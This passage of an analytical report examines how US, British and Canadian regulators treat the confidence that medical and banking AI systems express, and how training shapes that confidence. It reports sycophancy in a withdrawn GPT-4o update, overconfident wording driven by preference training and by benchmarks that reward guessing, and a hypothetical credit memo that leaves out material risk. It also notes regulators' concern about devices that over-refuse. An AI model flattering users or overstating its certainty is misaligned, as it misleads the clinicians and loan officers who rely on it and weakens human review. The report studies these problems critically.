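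The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias and urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* says this adds flexibility, with urgency now a factor that points towards device status. The practical effect may be small. The current guidance still excludes software intended for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision", on the grounds that the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. A pneumonia program for an emergency department, where a possible lung clot needs urgent attention, would probably be a device under either version.

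According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the revised guidance that the FDA issued on 6 January still indicated in at least one place, possibly through an oversight, that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. On 29 January the FDA replaced it with a version that includes a note about a minor correction deleting a reference to time-critical decisions.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | Guidance of 29 January 2026 |
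|---|---|---|
| Risk score or probability for a specific disease | Fails the third criterion | No general statement; the FDA will leave some examples alone |
| Single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third criterion | Fail the fourth criterion |
| Automation bias | Discussed under the third criterion | Discussed under the fourth criterion |
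| Information for the clinician | Detailed list | Largely the same list, with more emphasis on usability |

### When may software give one answer?

The FDA's new policy on single recommendations comes closer than anything in Article 14 to linking how software presents a result with how uncertain that result is. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may present several possibilities, or a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable".

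In the record-reading version of the pneumonia program, a pulmonary embolism at 20% is not highly improbable, so a vendor that displays only "The patient has pneumonia" falls outside the example and can't count on the FDA to refrain from enforcement. A vendor that lists both diagnoses faces much less regulatory risk. The uncertainty in the estimate therefore determines how many options the physician should see, but the vendor doesn't have to state the estimate or soften the wording of either option.

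The policy has two weak points. The FDA has given no threshold for "highly improbable", and the National Law Review's commentary notes that the guidance does not specify how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. The vendor makes that judgement first, and perhaps nobody reviews it unless something goes wrong.

The other weakness is that the vendor may base the judgement on the system's own probabilities. Suppose a program shows a single diagnosis whenever its estimate reaches 97%. If the estimates are accurate, 200 such diagnoses will include about six errors. If the program is overconfident and only 80% of these diagnoses are right, there will be about 40 errors. Overconfidence makes the diagnosis look too certain and also removes the list of alternatives that might have prompted the physician to reconsider.

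### Automation bias or trust in clinicians?

The revision settled, at least for now, a dispute about how far regulators should protect clinicians from their own tendency to defer.

The 2022 approach has a reasonable basis. A physician who sees one answer has to come up with the alternatives herself, which is hardest when she is in a hurry. Regulating such software as a device means that someone outside the company looks at the evidence before the product reaches patients. A vendor could still display "Pneumonia, 70%" after obtaining clearance, so the old guidance discouraged numbers only among companies that wanted to avoid device regulation.

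Marty Makary, who was FDA commissioner when the new guidance came out, defended the change publicly, including in a post on X cited in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*. He argued that the agency should trust clinicians to weigh software's output, and that the old rule gave companies an incentive to build dumber software. Under that rule, a developer whose program could identify the best option or quantify a risk did better commercially by leaving those results out.

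Makary's argument about numbers is strong. Accurate percentages help physicians decide which diagnoses to re-examine, so a rule that encourages vendors to hide them to prevent automation bias removes one of physicians' defences against it. Physicians are also familiar with probabilities from cardiovascular risk calculators and similar scores.

Makary's case for trusting clinicians is weaker when software gives a single recommendation. Trust makes sense if clinicians have what they need to disagree, but the 2026 guidance allows the percentage without requiring it. A vendor that used to list several options without percentages may now, in the right circumstances, give just one option without a percentage, which tells the physician less than before. We would need experiments on clinicians' reliance to find out whether she will check it anyway, because neither the FDA's guidance nor Makary's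 case answers that question.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the revisions incremental, which seems right about their treatment of automation bias itself. The guidance still discusses the bias, and the FDA still holds that urgency makes it worse. But the FDA dropped the inference that automation bias makes a single answer suspect.

### What the clinician should be able to see

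To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide four kinds of information:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs as input, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
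- relevant facts about the individual patient and other "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

Developers may take a different approach if it enables independent review equally well. The FDA expects an adequate explanation whether or not the software is proprietary.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that this list carries over from 2022 but that the FDA now puts much more emphasis on usability. The FDA recommends that developers avoid overloading clinicians, put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available as appropriate. These recommendations concern layout, which is part of interaction style. Placing a crucial limitation eight screens down would be hard to reconcile with them.

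Of the four items, the one about knowns and unknowns comes closest to addressing expressed confidence. It is the only one that concerns the individual output, and the FDA explains that such context may help clinicians assess the "strength/limitations" of a recommendation. A probability would help with that, so a developer could reasonably read the item as covering it. But the FDA's examples of unknowns are all defects in the input. If the pneumonia program has complete, uncorrupted input and still gives a probability of only 70%, a developer could just as reasonably conclude that there is nothing to report.

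One of the FDA's worked examples illustrates the fourth criterion. A program reads a patient's medical record, including her latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options after her annual mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The labelling describes its purpose, users and outputs, and the decision isn't urgent. The FDA still classes the program as a device, for three reasons. The program does not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record and the radiologist's report. It leaves out details of the development and validation data, such as whether the two sets were independent and how cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity, so clinicians can't judge whether the results apply to their patients. It also gives no information about the key variables behind the recommendation.

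Suppose the company corrects all of this. The screen now lists the inputs, links to a full account of the validation data and shows that dense breast tissue and family history had the most influence. The company then has to choose a line to put above the options:

- "Supplemental ultrasound is clearly the best option for this patient."
- "Supplemental ultrasound ranks first, narrowly ahead of routine screening."

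If the program scored the two options almost equally, the first line is misleading. The inputs, the validation data and the influential variables are the same in both cases, so none of the FDA's three objections would distinguish between them. The third criterion may help a little, because software must not "replace or direct" the clinician's judgement. The FDA's examples of acceptable software also repeatedly describe outputs for a professional "to consider", which would count against "Order an ultrasound". But a developer can turn an order into advice by changing the verb, and the advice may still sound far more certain than the program's scores justify.

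Another example shows the kind of uncertainty the FDA does expect software to disclose. A program for patients with chronic lung disease uses age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up options such as a chest scan or an office visit. It qualifies for the exclusion partly because it points out limitations, including the number of days without step data and high variability from day to day. A physician who sees that nine days are missing has a specific reason to doubt the recommendation for that patient. She still doesn't learn how likely the recommendation is to be right, given the data from the remaining days.

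### When the software is a device

If software fails any of the criteria and the FDA does not exercise enforcement discretion, the device rules apply. These rules give the agency more control over what the software displays. The degree of control depends on the device's risk class, which runs from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk).

Labelling is the most general requirement. Federal law requires a device's labelling to give adequate directions for use or, for a prescription device, the information a professional needs to use it safely, including hazards and precautions. A device is also misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading. These rules work well for a claim such as "detects 95% of pneumonias", which the FDA can check against the supporting study. They were designed for text that comes with a product and is the same for every patient. Applying them to a sentence that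 a language model writes for one patient would extend them well beyond that purpose.

Human factors testing looks more directly at how the reviewer uses the software. Under 2016 FDA guidance, a manufacturer identifies the critical tasks, those in which a user's mistake could cause serious harm, and watches representative users perform them on the final interface in realistic conditions. For a diagnostic program, interpreting the result could well be a critical task. If testing showed that physicians read "findings suggest pneumonia" as near certainty, the manufacturer would have to address that before marketing the product.

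For the test to reveal overreliance, the manufacturer has to include some wrong outputs, as in the Spanish guide's "forced error" mode. If the software were right every time, a physician who accepted every output without checking it would get a perfect score.

The FDA proposed more specific advice in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices dated 7 January 2025 (transcribed by Innolitics, 2025). The draft was issued for comment and was not for implementation. Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* describes 64 pages on what companies should document and submit, with appendices on designing for transparency and validating performance. Under the draft, developers would thus design and justify the interface from the start, and their documentation would be a natural place to explain why they show a probability or leave it out.

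According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), on 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared an UpDoc device in which a language model conducts the conversation under a clinician's supervision, with a fixed protocol operating underneath. The protocol makes the clinical content predictable, but how reassuring or certain the conversation sounds still depends on the model, so wording needs separate attention when a device uses a language model.

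### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which goes further on tone than any of the guidance. The paper stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. It contains 26 questions for the public.

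The main idea is to assess these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. A device would first sit a battery of tests outside the clinic, then show in more realistic settings that it works, then face further checks once in use. Innolitics lists ten elements in the proposed battery. Three of them bear on how an output sounds:

- **Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral.** False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure.
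- **Communication and comprehension.** Testers would look at whether users understand the output, and at empathy, coercive language and automation bias.
- **Recognising emergencies.** Testers would check, among other things, whether the device resists reassuring a user too much as a situation develops.

The first of these treats expressed confidence as a testable property of the device, and the device can fail the test. Neither the CDS guidance nor Article 14 does this. The tests apply to the product as users will encounter it, not to the underlying model, so a company that tuned a well-calibrated model to sound more decisive would have to test the more decisive version.

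The FDA is also concerned about excessive caution. A device would do badly if it refused too many legitimate requests or sent every patient to the emergency department. This would discourage the defensive over-warning that Laux and Ruschemeier feared under the AI Act.

How much testing a device needs would depend on the consequences of relying on a wrong output and on how independently the device acts. Independence ranges from giving plain information, such as a cardiovascular risk score, through giving information that pushes the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision and acting with full autonomy. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, but advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to hospital would rank high, even though the device only provides information. The FDA would judge how strongly an output directs the user by its substance, so a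 firm instruction would still count as one if the device added "talk to your doctor". It would also assess conversations over several turns, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling someone what to do.

The FDA's suggested methods fall short of these ambitions. To confirm performance in realistic settings, it suggests five approaches: testing on past patients' data, running the device silently alongside normal care, conversations with trained actors, having clinicians judge its outputs, and prospective studies. Neither tests on past data nor silent running can show whether a confident tone would sway clinicians, because the people treating the patient don't see the outputs. Clinicians who judge outputs as assessors are also in a different position from those who need an answer while patients wait. A prospective study with clinicians using the device would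 show overreliance most clearly, but the FDA says it might not require one in every case.

### How people responded

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading risk by independence and consequences but asks for objective criteria for deciding when an output directs action. It accepts that a disclaimer doesn't make an output less directive, but says companies need to know what does. That request is fair because two companies could classify the sentence "Most people with these symptoms should be seen today" differently, and the FDA's reviewers might disagree as well.

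The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies human-like ability. It prefers tests on particular tasks that identify where a system performs reliably, where it does not and "what uncertainties remain". The results would be useful in a manual, but such testing is less demanding than the FDA's element on calibration, because a company can list a system's uncertainties in its documentation while the system's outputs still sound certain to users.

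The Chamber also proposes that the risk assessment take account of any human reviewer between the output and the clinical decision, and of that person's qualifications. A device whose output a physician reviews could then face lighter requirements. This is sensible if the physician catches errors, but a persuasive output makes her less likely to do so. If the FDA relaxes requirements because there is a reviewer, it would make sense to ask for evidence that the reviewer still disagrees with the device when the device is wrong.

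*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers are urging the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these products, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. ATA Action, a telemedicine group, also asked for manufacturer accountability, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026). The argument is especially strong for expressed confidence, because a physician can't measure how often a system's confident statements are right from the few dozen she sees, while the manufacturer can test thousands.

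*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises a more basic problem. Companies normally base a test's pass marks on design requirements, and the paper does not explain how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary. For calibration, the missing requirement would be something like a limit on the gap between how sure the device sounds and how often it is right. Without a figure, each company decides for itself what counts as "false confidence".

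The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises device makers and has argued for this trade since 2024, considers it the most important idea in the paper, because a study before launch captures only one version of a product. Lenz doubts this will happen, because the FDA has suggested similar trades before and been reluctant to make them. Monitoring would be useful for checking tone either way, because repeating the original calibration tests would show whether an update to the underlying model had made the product sound more certain.

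Any of this could take a long time to become policy. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA took years to issue key guidance after its first discussion paper on AI devices, in 2019. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. In 2020, for example, it began accepting plans for pre-approved software changes, well before it had issued guidance on them. The first American standard for how certain a medical AI may sound could likewise come from what the FDA asks of one company about one product.

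## What do bank model-risk rules say about communicating uncertainty?

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, advised lenders to show decision makers how uncertain a model's estimates were. In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this advice with a shorter text that drops most of it and does not cover generative AI.

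### Checking the model, not each loan

Banks use models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, what a bond is worth, or how much capital they need to absorb losses. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on these estimates. The model may be wrong, or the bank may misuse a sound one, for instance by applying a model built on salaried borrowers to the self-employed.

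Model risk management covers a model from development through use. For a model that estimates the chance that a business will default within a year, developers state its purpose, choose the data and method, and test it on borrowers and periods they did not use to build it. Validators then examine whether the design makes sense and compare the estimates with what happened. Once the model is in use, staff monitor whether it still performs well as the economy and the bank's products and customers change.

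Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's estimates with what happened, can test calibration. If the model gives each of 1,000 businesses a 4% chance of default, about 40 should default. If defaults were independent, the number would seldom fall outside about 28 to 52 by chance, so 80 defaults would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low. In practice, defaults cluster in recessions, so a validator would allow a wider range. Article 14 contains no such test, and the FDA has only raised the idea of one for generative devices.

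The guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective people who can find a model's flaws and get them fixed. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators need some distance from the people who built the model, enough technical skill to criticise it, and enough authority that developers can't ignore them. The Federal Reserve's 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes the principle in much the same way.

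Like the maker of a medical device, a validator can check thousands of past estimates, which a loan officer can't do. The validator can also press the bank to correct or reject the model, but doesn't review the application on the officer's desk. The validators' knowledge of the model's weaknesses helps the officer only if it reaches her, and the obvious place to include it is the report that presents the model's estimate.

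### What the 2011 guidance asked of reports

The 2011 guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, treated that report as part of the model. It defined a model as having an input component, a processing component that produced the estimates, and a reporting component that "translates the estimates into useful business information". Validation was supposed to cover all three, so a bank that followed the guidance had to check how the estimates were displayed as well as the mathematics behind them.

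The Federal Reserve and OCC said reports for business decisions should be "clear and comprehensible" and allow for the fact that modellers and decision makers may interpret them differently. They favoured reports that give a range of estimates under different scenarios and assumptions, because these show decision makers how accurate and stable the model is. They also said a range can signal uncertainty and "avoid spurious precision" better than a single figure.

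An estimate can express too much confidence by being too precise. Reporting a borrower's default risk as 4.17% suggests that the model can distinguish it from a risk of 4.18%, when other reasonable assumptions might have produced anything from 2% to 9%. Even if the estimate is as good as the data allow, the decimals overstate its accuracy.

The agencies said ranges "can" help but didn't require them, and they accepted that sometimes a bank can assess uncertainty only in words. But the advice had some force because validators were supposed to check that reports were accurate, complete and informative, and that they contained "appropriate indicators of model performance and limitations". A bank that lacked the data to validate a model before using it was supposed to tell users so in its reports.

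Banks often adjust a model's output to be on the safe side. In the 2011 guidance, the agencies also warned that doing this too much "can lead model users to discount the model outputs". They asked banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed, and to communicate this to users.

Regulators also recognized that people are less likely to challenge an output that benefits them. For example, a loan officer whose bonus depends on lending volume has little reason to question an estimate that makes a borrower look safe. She would be least likely to challenge a confident report when it favored making the loan.

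Banks were also supposed to track overrides, the cases in which users ignored, altered or reversed the model's output. The agencies took a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that the model needed work. Their discussion of overrides doesn't cover very low rates, which might mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is really checking it. A bank can find out which only by examining the outputs that users accepted.

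### What survived in April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued the replacement guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, along with advances in modelling, as reasons for the change. The new guidance omits the passages on clear reports, ranges and spurious precision. It also drops the reporting component from the definition of a model, and now defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that processes data into quantitative estimates.

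The nearest surviving passage, a sentence about the risk that remains after validation, says that users of model output "benefit from understanding and communicating limitations", as well as from monitoring performance and supplementing the output with other information. This describes a benefit rather than something a bank should do, and it shifts the work of communicating to the users. In 2011 the report was supposed to inform the loan officer about the model's limitations. Now nobody in particular has to explain them to her, although she benefits from understanding them. The Federal Reserve text is firmer about models that a bank uses before validation is complete. For those, sound practice includes informing "relevant stakeholders" of the limitations.

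A model's limitations are also the same for every applicant, while a range of 2% to 9% is specific to one borrower. The 2026 text uses the word "uncertainty" only once, in a warning about extending a model beyond its intended purpose.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Includes a reporting component | Covers the production of quantitative estimates |
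| Reports to decision makers | Should be clear; validators check them | No equivalent passage |
| Ranges of estimates | Commended as a signal of uncertainty | Not mentioned |
| Comparing estimates with outcomes | Core part of validation | Core part of validation |
| Overrides by users | Banks should track and analyse them | Not mentioned |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model and its use |

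Banks can also depart from the new guidance more easily. The 2011 text referred to "supervisory expectations" and asked all banks to align their policies with them. The 2026 text sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to a smaller bank with unusually many or complex models. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

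A bank that already reports ranges can continue to, and probably will if its senior managers are used to seeing them. But if a new report omits the range, a validator can no longer cite a passage in the guidance that commends including it. This doesn't mean that regulators now want banks to hide uncertainty.

### One borrower, two documents

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets is considering a $2 million loan to a company that makes machine parts. The bank's credit model estimates a 4% chance of default within a year. That estimate falls to 2% if the company's largest customer renews its contract and rises to 9% if the customer leaves.

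If the company defaults, the bank expects to lose 45% of the loan, or $900,000. The expected loss is therefore $36,000 at the central estimate, $18,000 at the low end and $81,000 at the high end. If the bank would earn $50,000 from the loan over the year, after all costs except defaults, the loan is worth making at a 4% chance of default but not above about 5.6%. The decision depends on the customer's contract, and a loan officer who sees the range knows to ask about it.

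The 2026 guidance covers the credit model. It would still apply if the model used machine learning, because the agencies excluded only generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence.

The bank also uses a language model to draft a memo for the loan officer from the company's accounts, the credit model's results and recent news. The memo reads: "This is a strong credit with stable cash flow and a low risk of default. We recommend approval." It leaves out the range and the contract, so an officer who reads only the memo has no reason to ask about the contract. The memo relies on the same 4% estimate as the credit model's report, but the guidance doesn't cover the language model.

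Removing the exclusion might not be enough to bring the memo under the guidance, which covers methods that produce quantitative estimates. "A strong credit" is not a quantitative estimate, so the agencies would probably have to change the definition too. The AI Act, by contrast, classifies credit assessment by its use, so software that assesses a person's creditworthiness can be high-risk whether it produces a score or a written assessment.

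The 2011 definition also required quantitative output, but its reporting component might have covered the memo, which turns a 4% estimate into advice for a loan officer, as that component was meant to do. On this reading, validators should have checked the memo for appropriate indicators of the credit model's limitations, and they would have found none. A bank could have disputed this reading because the agencies wrote the passage long before banks had language models, but it would have had to make that argument.

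The agencies say they left out generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". This reason has some merit, because the usual validation methods suit language models poorly. A bank can compare a 4% default estimate with actual defaults a year later, but "strong credit" corresponds to no agreed number, and the model may word the next memo differently even if the facts are the same.

Still, a bank could test the wording without waiting a year. It could take several hundred past memos, group them by how safe they make the borrower sound, and look up the credit model's estimate for each. If the borrowers described as "low risk" have estimates anywhere from 1% to 9%, the officer learns very little from the phrase.

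Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about automation complacency, in which inattentive workers miss the mistakes of AI models that are usually right.

### What governs the memo instead

In the footnote that excludes generative AI, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. One bank might require every memo to quote the credit model's range, while another might decide that having a loan officer read the memo is enough. The footnote gives an examiner little basis for objecting to the second bank. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* similarly complains that bankers have to sort out many concerns about AI for themselves.

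In April the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. The announcement did not mention how AI systems present their output, so it is unclear whether the request will cover that.

By June, supervisors were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November, the OCC announced a framework for its examiners in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the agency's new name for artificial intelligence following a recent executive order. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, and the uses it covers include credit decisions.

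In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could be stronger where a failure would do more damage, however simple or sophisticated the technology. This seems to favour close attention to the credit memo, since a bad loan is expensive. But the OCC's example of a tool that may present less risk is a sophisticated model "limited to internal drafting assistance", and a credit memo is an internal draft. An examiner would put the tool in a low tier based on its task, but might put it in a high one based on the decision that follows.

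The degree of human oversight can also affect the classification. A bank could then justify lighter controls by citing human review, even though the memo's confident tone has weakened that review. The Chamber of Commerce's proposal for medical devices raises the same problem.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what the OCC means by human oversight. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, and a "human on the loop" actively monitors the system with the authority and practical ability to intervene. The framework's reporting component covers internal reports on the bank's AI, including who is accountable for each important use and what incidents have occurred. These reports are useful to a board, but they would not show a loan officer how far to trust a particular memo.

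The performance-monitoring component may be more useful because it covers not only average performance but also rare events that could cause material harm. A bank could count a confident memo about a company that soon defaults as such an event. The law firm notes that the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks, so doing this would be voluntary.

The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and discloses that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Readers can tell little from this about what the reviewer checked, and the same would be true if a bank gave that assurance about its credit memos.

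Better Markets, an advocacy group, says the regulators' framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). This objection concerns applicants more than reviewers, but an officer who receives only a confident verdict has no reasons to give the applicant. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite.

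### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian supervisors define a model more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, published its model-risk principles, SS1/23, in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. The definition in SS1/23 includes qualitative as well as quantitative output, so a bank could not exclude the loan memo just because it is text.

The British principles also cover adjustments to a model's output where the model does not adequately reflect risks and uncertainties. On these grounds, a bank might raise the machine-parts company's estimate from 4% to 6%. The loan would then no longer look worthwhile to the loan officer, but she still wouldn't learn that the answer depends on one customer's contract.

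In September 2025, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published a revised Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. A Canadian bank would therefore find it harder than an American one to leave its memo-writing system out of model risk management. The bank's validators would still need a standard for deciding when a phrase like "a strong credit" is too confident.

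Some executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, doubt that putting a person in the loop is the right place to start and suggest that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). If managers answer for loan losses, they have a reason to care whether the memos are overconfident. But a business loan can take a year or more to go bad, and by then the bank's officers may have approved many more loans based on memos written in the same tone.

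## What determines how confident an AI sounds, and can it be measured?

A language model could describe the machine-parts company as "a strong credit", "probably a sound credit" or "sound if its largest customer stays". The wording depends partly on the probabilities the model calculates, but also on its training and instructions.

### From probabilities to sentences

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token and selects one, usually one of the most likely. If a question has four lettered options, the probability the model assigns to the letter B directly measures its confidence in that answer.

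These probabilities can be accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces charts of how OpenAI's GPT-4 did on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the developer rewards some responses over others. Pretraining favours accurate probabilities because it penalises the model for giving a low probability to the text that comes next. If the model's high probabilities were systematically too high, scaling them down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct them.

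In free text, the probability of a sentence is a weaker measure of the model's confidence, because the same claim can be worded in many ways. A model may split the probability of one diagnosis among wordings such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "This looks like pneumonia", so each sentence can have a low probability even when the model is confident in the diagnosis. Readers can't see these probabilities in the text, and as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues note in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), companies that use a commercial model over the internet often can't obtain them.

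A company can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai and his co-authors asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Someone who saw all three would realise the model was guessing, but a reviewer normally sees only one output, and each date looked like a fact.

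The other option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that this number is also generated text, because the model has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". That is a good reason to test such numbers, but not to dismiss them. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), models trained on human preferences can state confidence scores that are more reliable than their underlying probabilities.

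### What training rewards

Developers typically train a model on human preferences by asking people to compare pairs of answers, building a "reward model" that predicts which answer they would prefer, and adjusting the language model to score well on it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. The effect should be strongest where people can't check the answers. For example, someone with no medical training who can't tell which of two diagnoses is right may choose the one that sounds surer.

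*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that people also prefer answers that agree with them. This encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy can make a model sound more or less certain. For example, if a physician says that she suspects a blood clot, a sycophantic model may hedge a pneumonia diagnosis that it would otherwise have stated firmly. But Kalai's paper cites evidence that preference training also reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

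The paper's main argument is that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at most. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra tests for made-up answers can outweigh this disadvantage.

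"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks state a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9. A model with a 70% chance of being right about a pneumonia diagnosis would lose two points on average by answering, so it does better to abstain.

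The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it explains less well why the answers sound so assured, because a benchmark that grades only the final choice can give "B" and "probably B" the same mark. Preference training and the developer's choices about style are more likely causes of the assured wording.

### An update that changed the style

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, because it made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had noticed a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

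The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. In its early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

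OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, so that approval was a poor check on it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

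OpenAI didn't proactively announce the changes because it expected them to be subtle. A bank whose staff used ChatGPT to draft credit memos could have received more agreeable drafts for several days without knowing why. The episode concerned flattery more than stated certainty, but it shows that a developer can accidentally change a model's interaction style even when test results are good.

Developers often change a model's style deliberately. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes a 3 March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Cutting caveats makes the remaining ones more useful if the model had attached the removed ones to everything, but it misleads readers if those caveats reflected real doubt. OpenAI doesn't say in the notes which happened, and gives no calibration results there from before and after the update.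 Style updates in February and May 2026 also applied to the model versions that other companies build into their products.

### Developers' rules for their own models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. Under the version of 27 October 2025, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, and should be more explicit when the stakes are high. A 70% diagnosis of pneumonia with a possible blood clot easily meets that test. By default, the model should use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" and avoid percentages unless the user or developer requests them. A "developer" here is a company that builds a product on OpenAI's model. The AI Act would usually call that company the product's provider.

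Such a company can change the style with its own instructions. The section on uncertainty is only a "guideline", so context alone can override it. An instruction such as "Write short, decisive summaries for busy clinicians" might be enough to remove the hedges. Only an explicit instruction from a company or user can override the sycophancy section's rule that a model should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. The same protection applies to a rule against withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, which arguably covers a serious doubt about a diagnosis.

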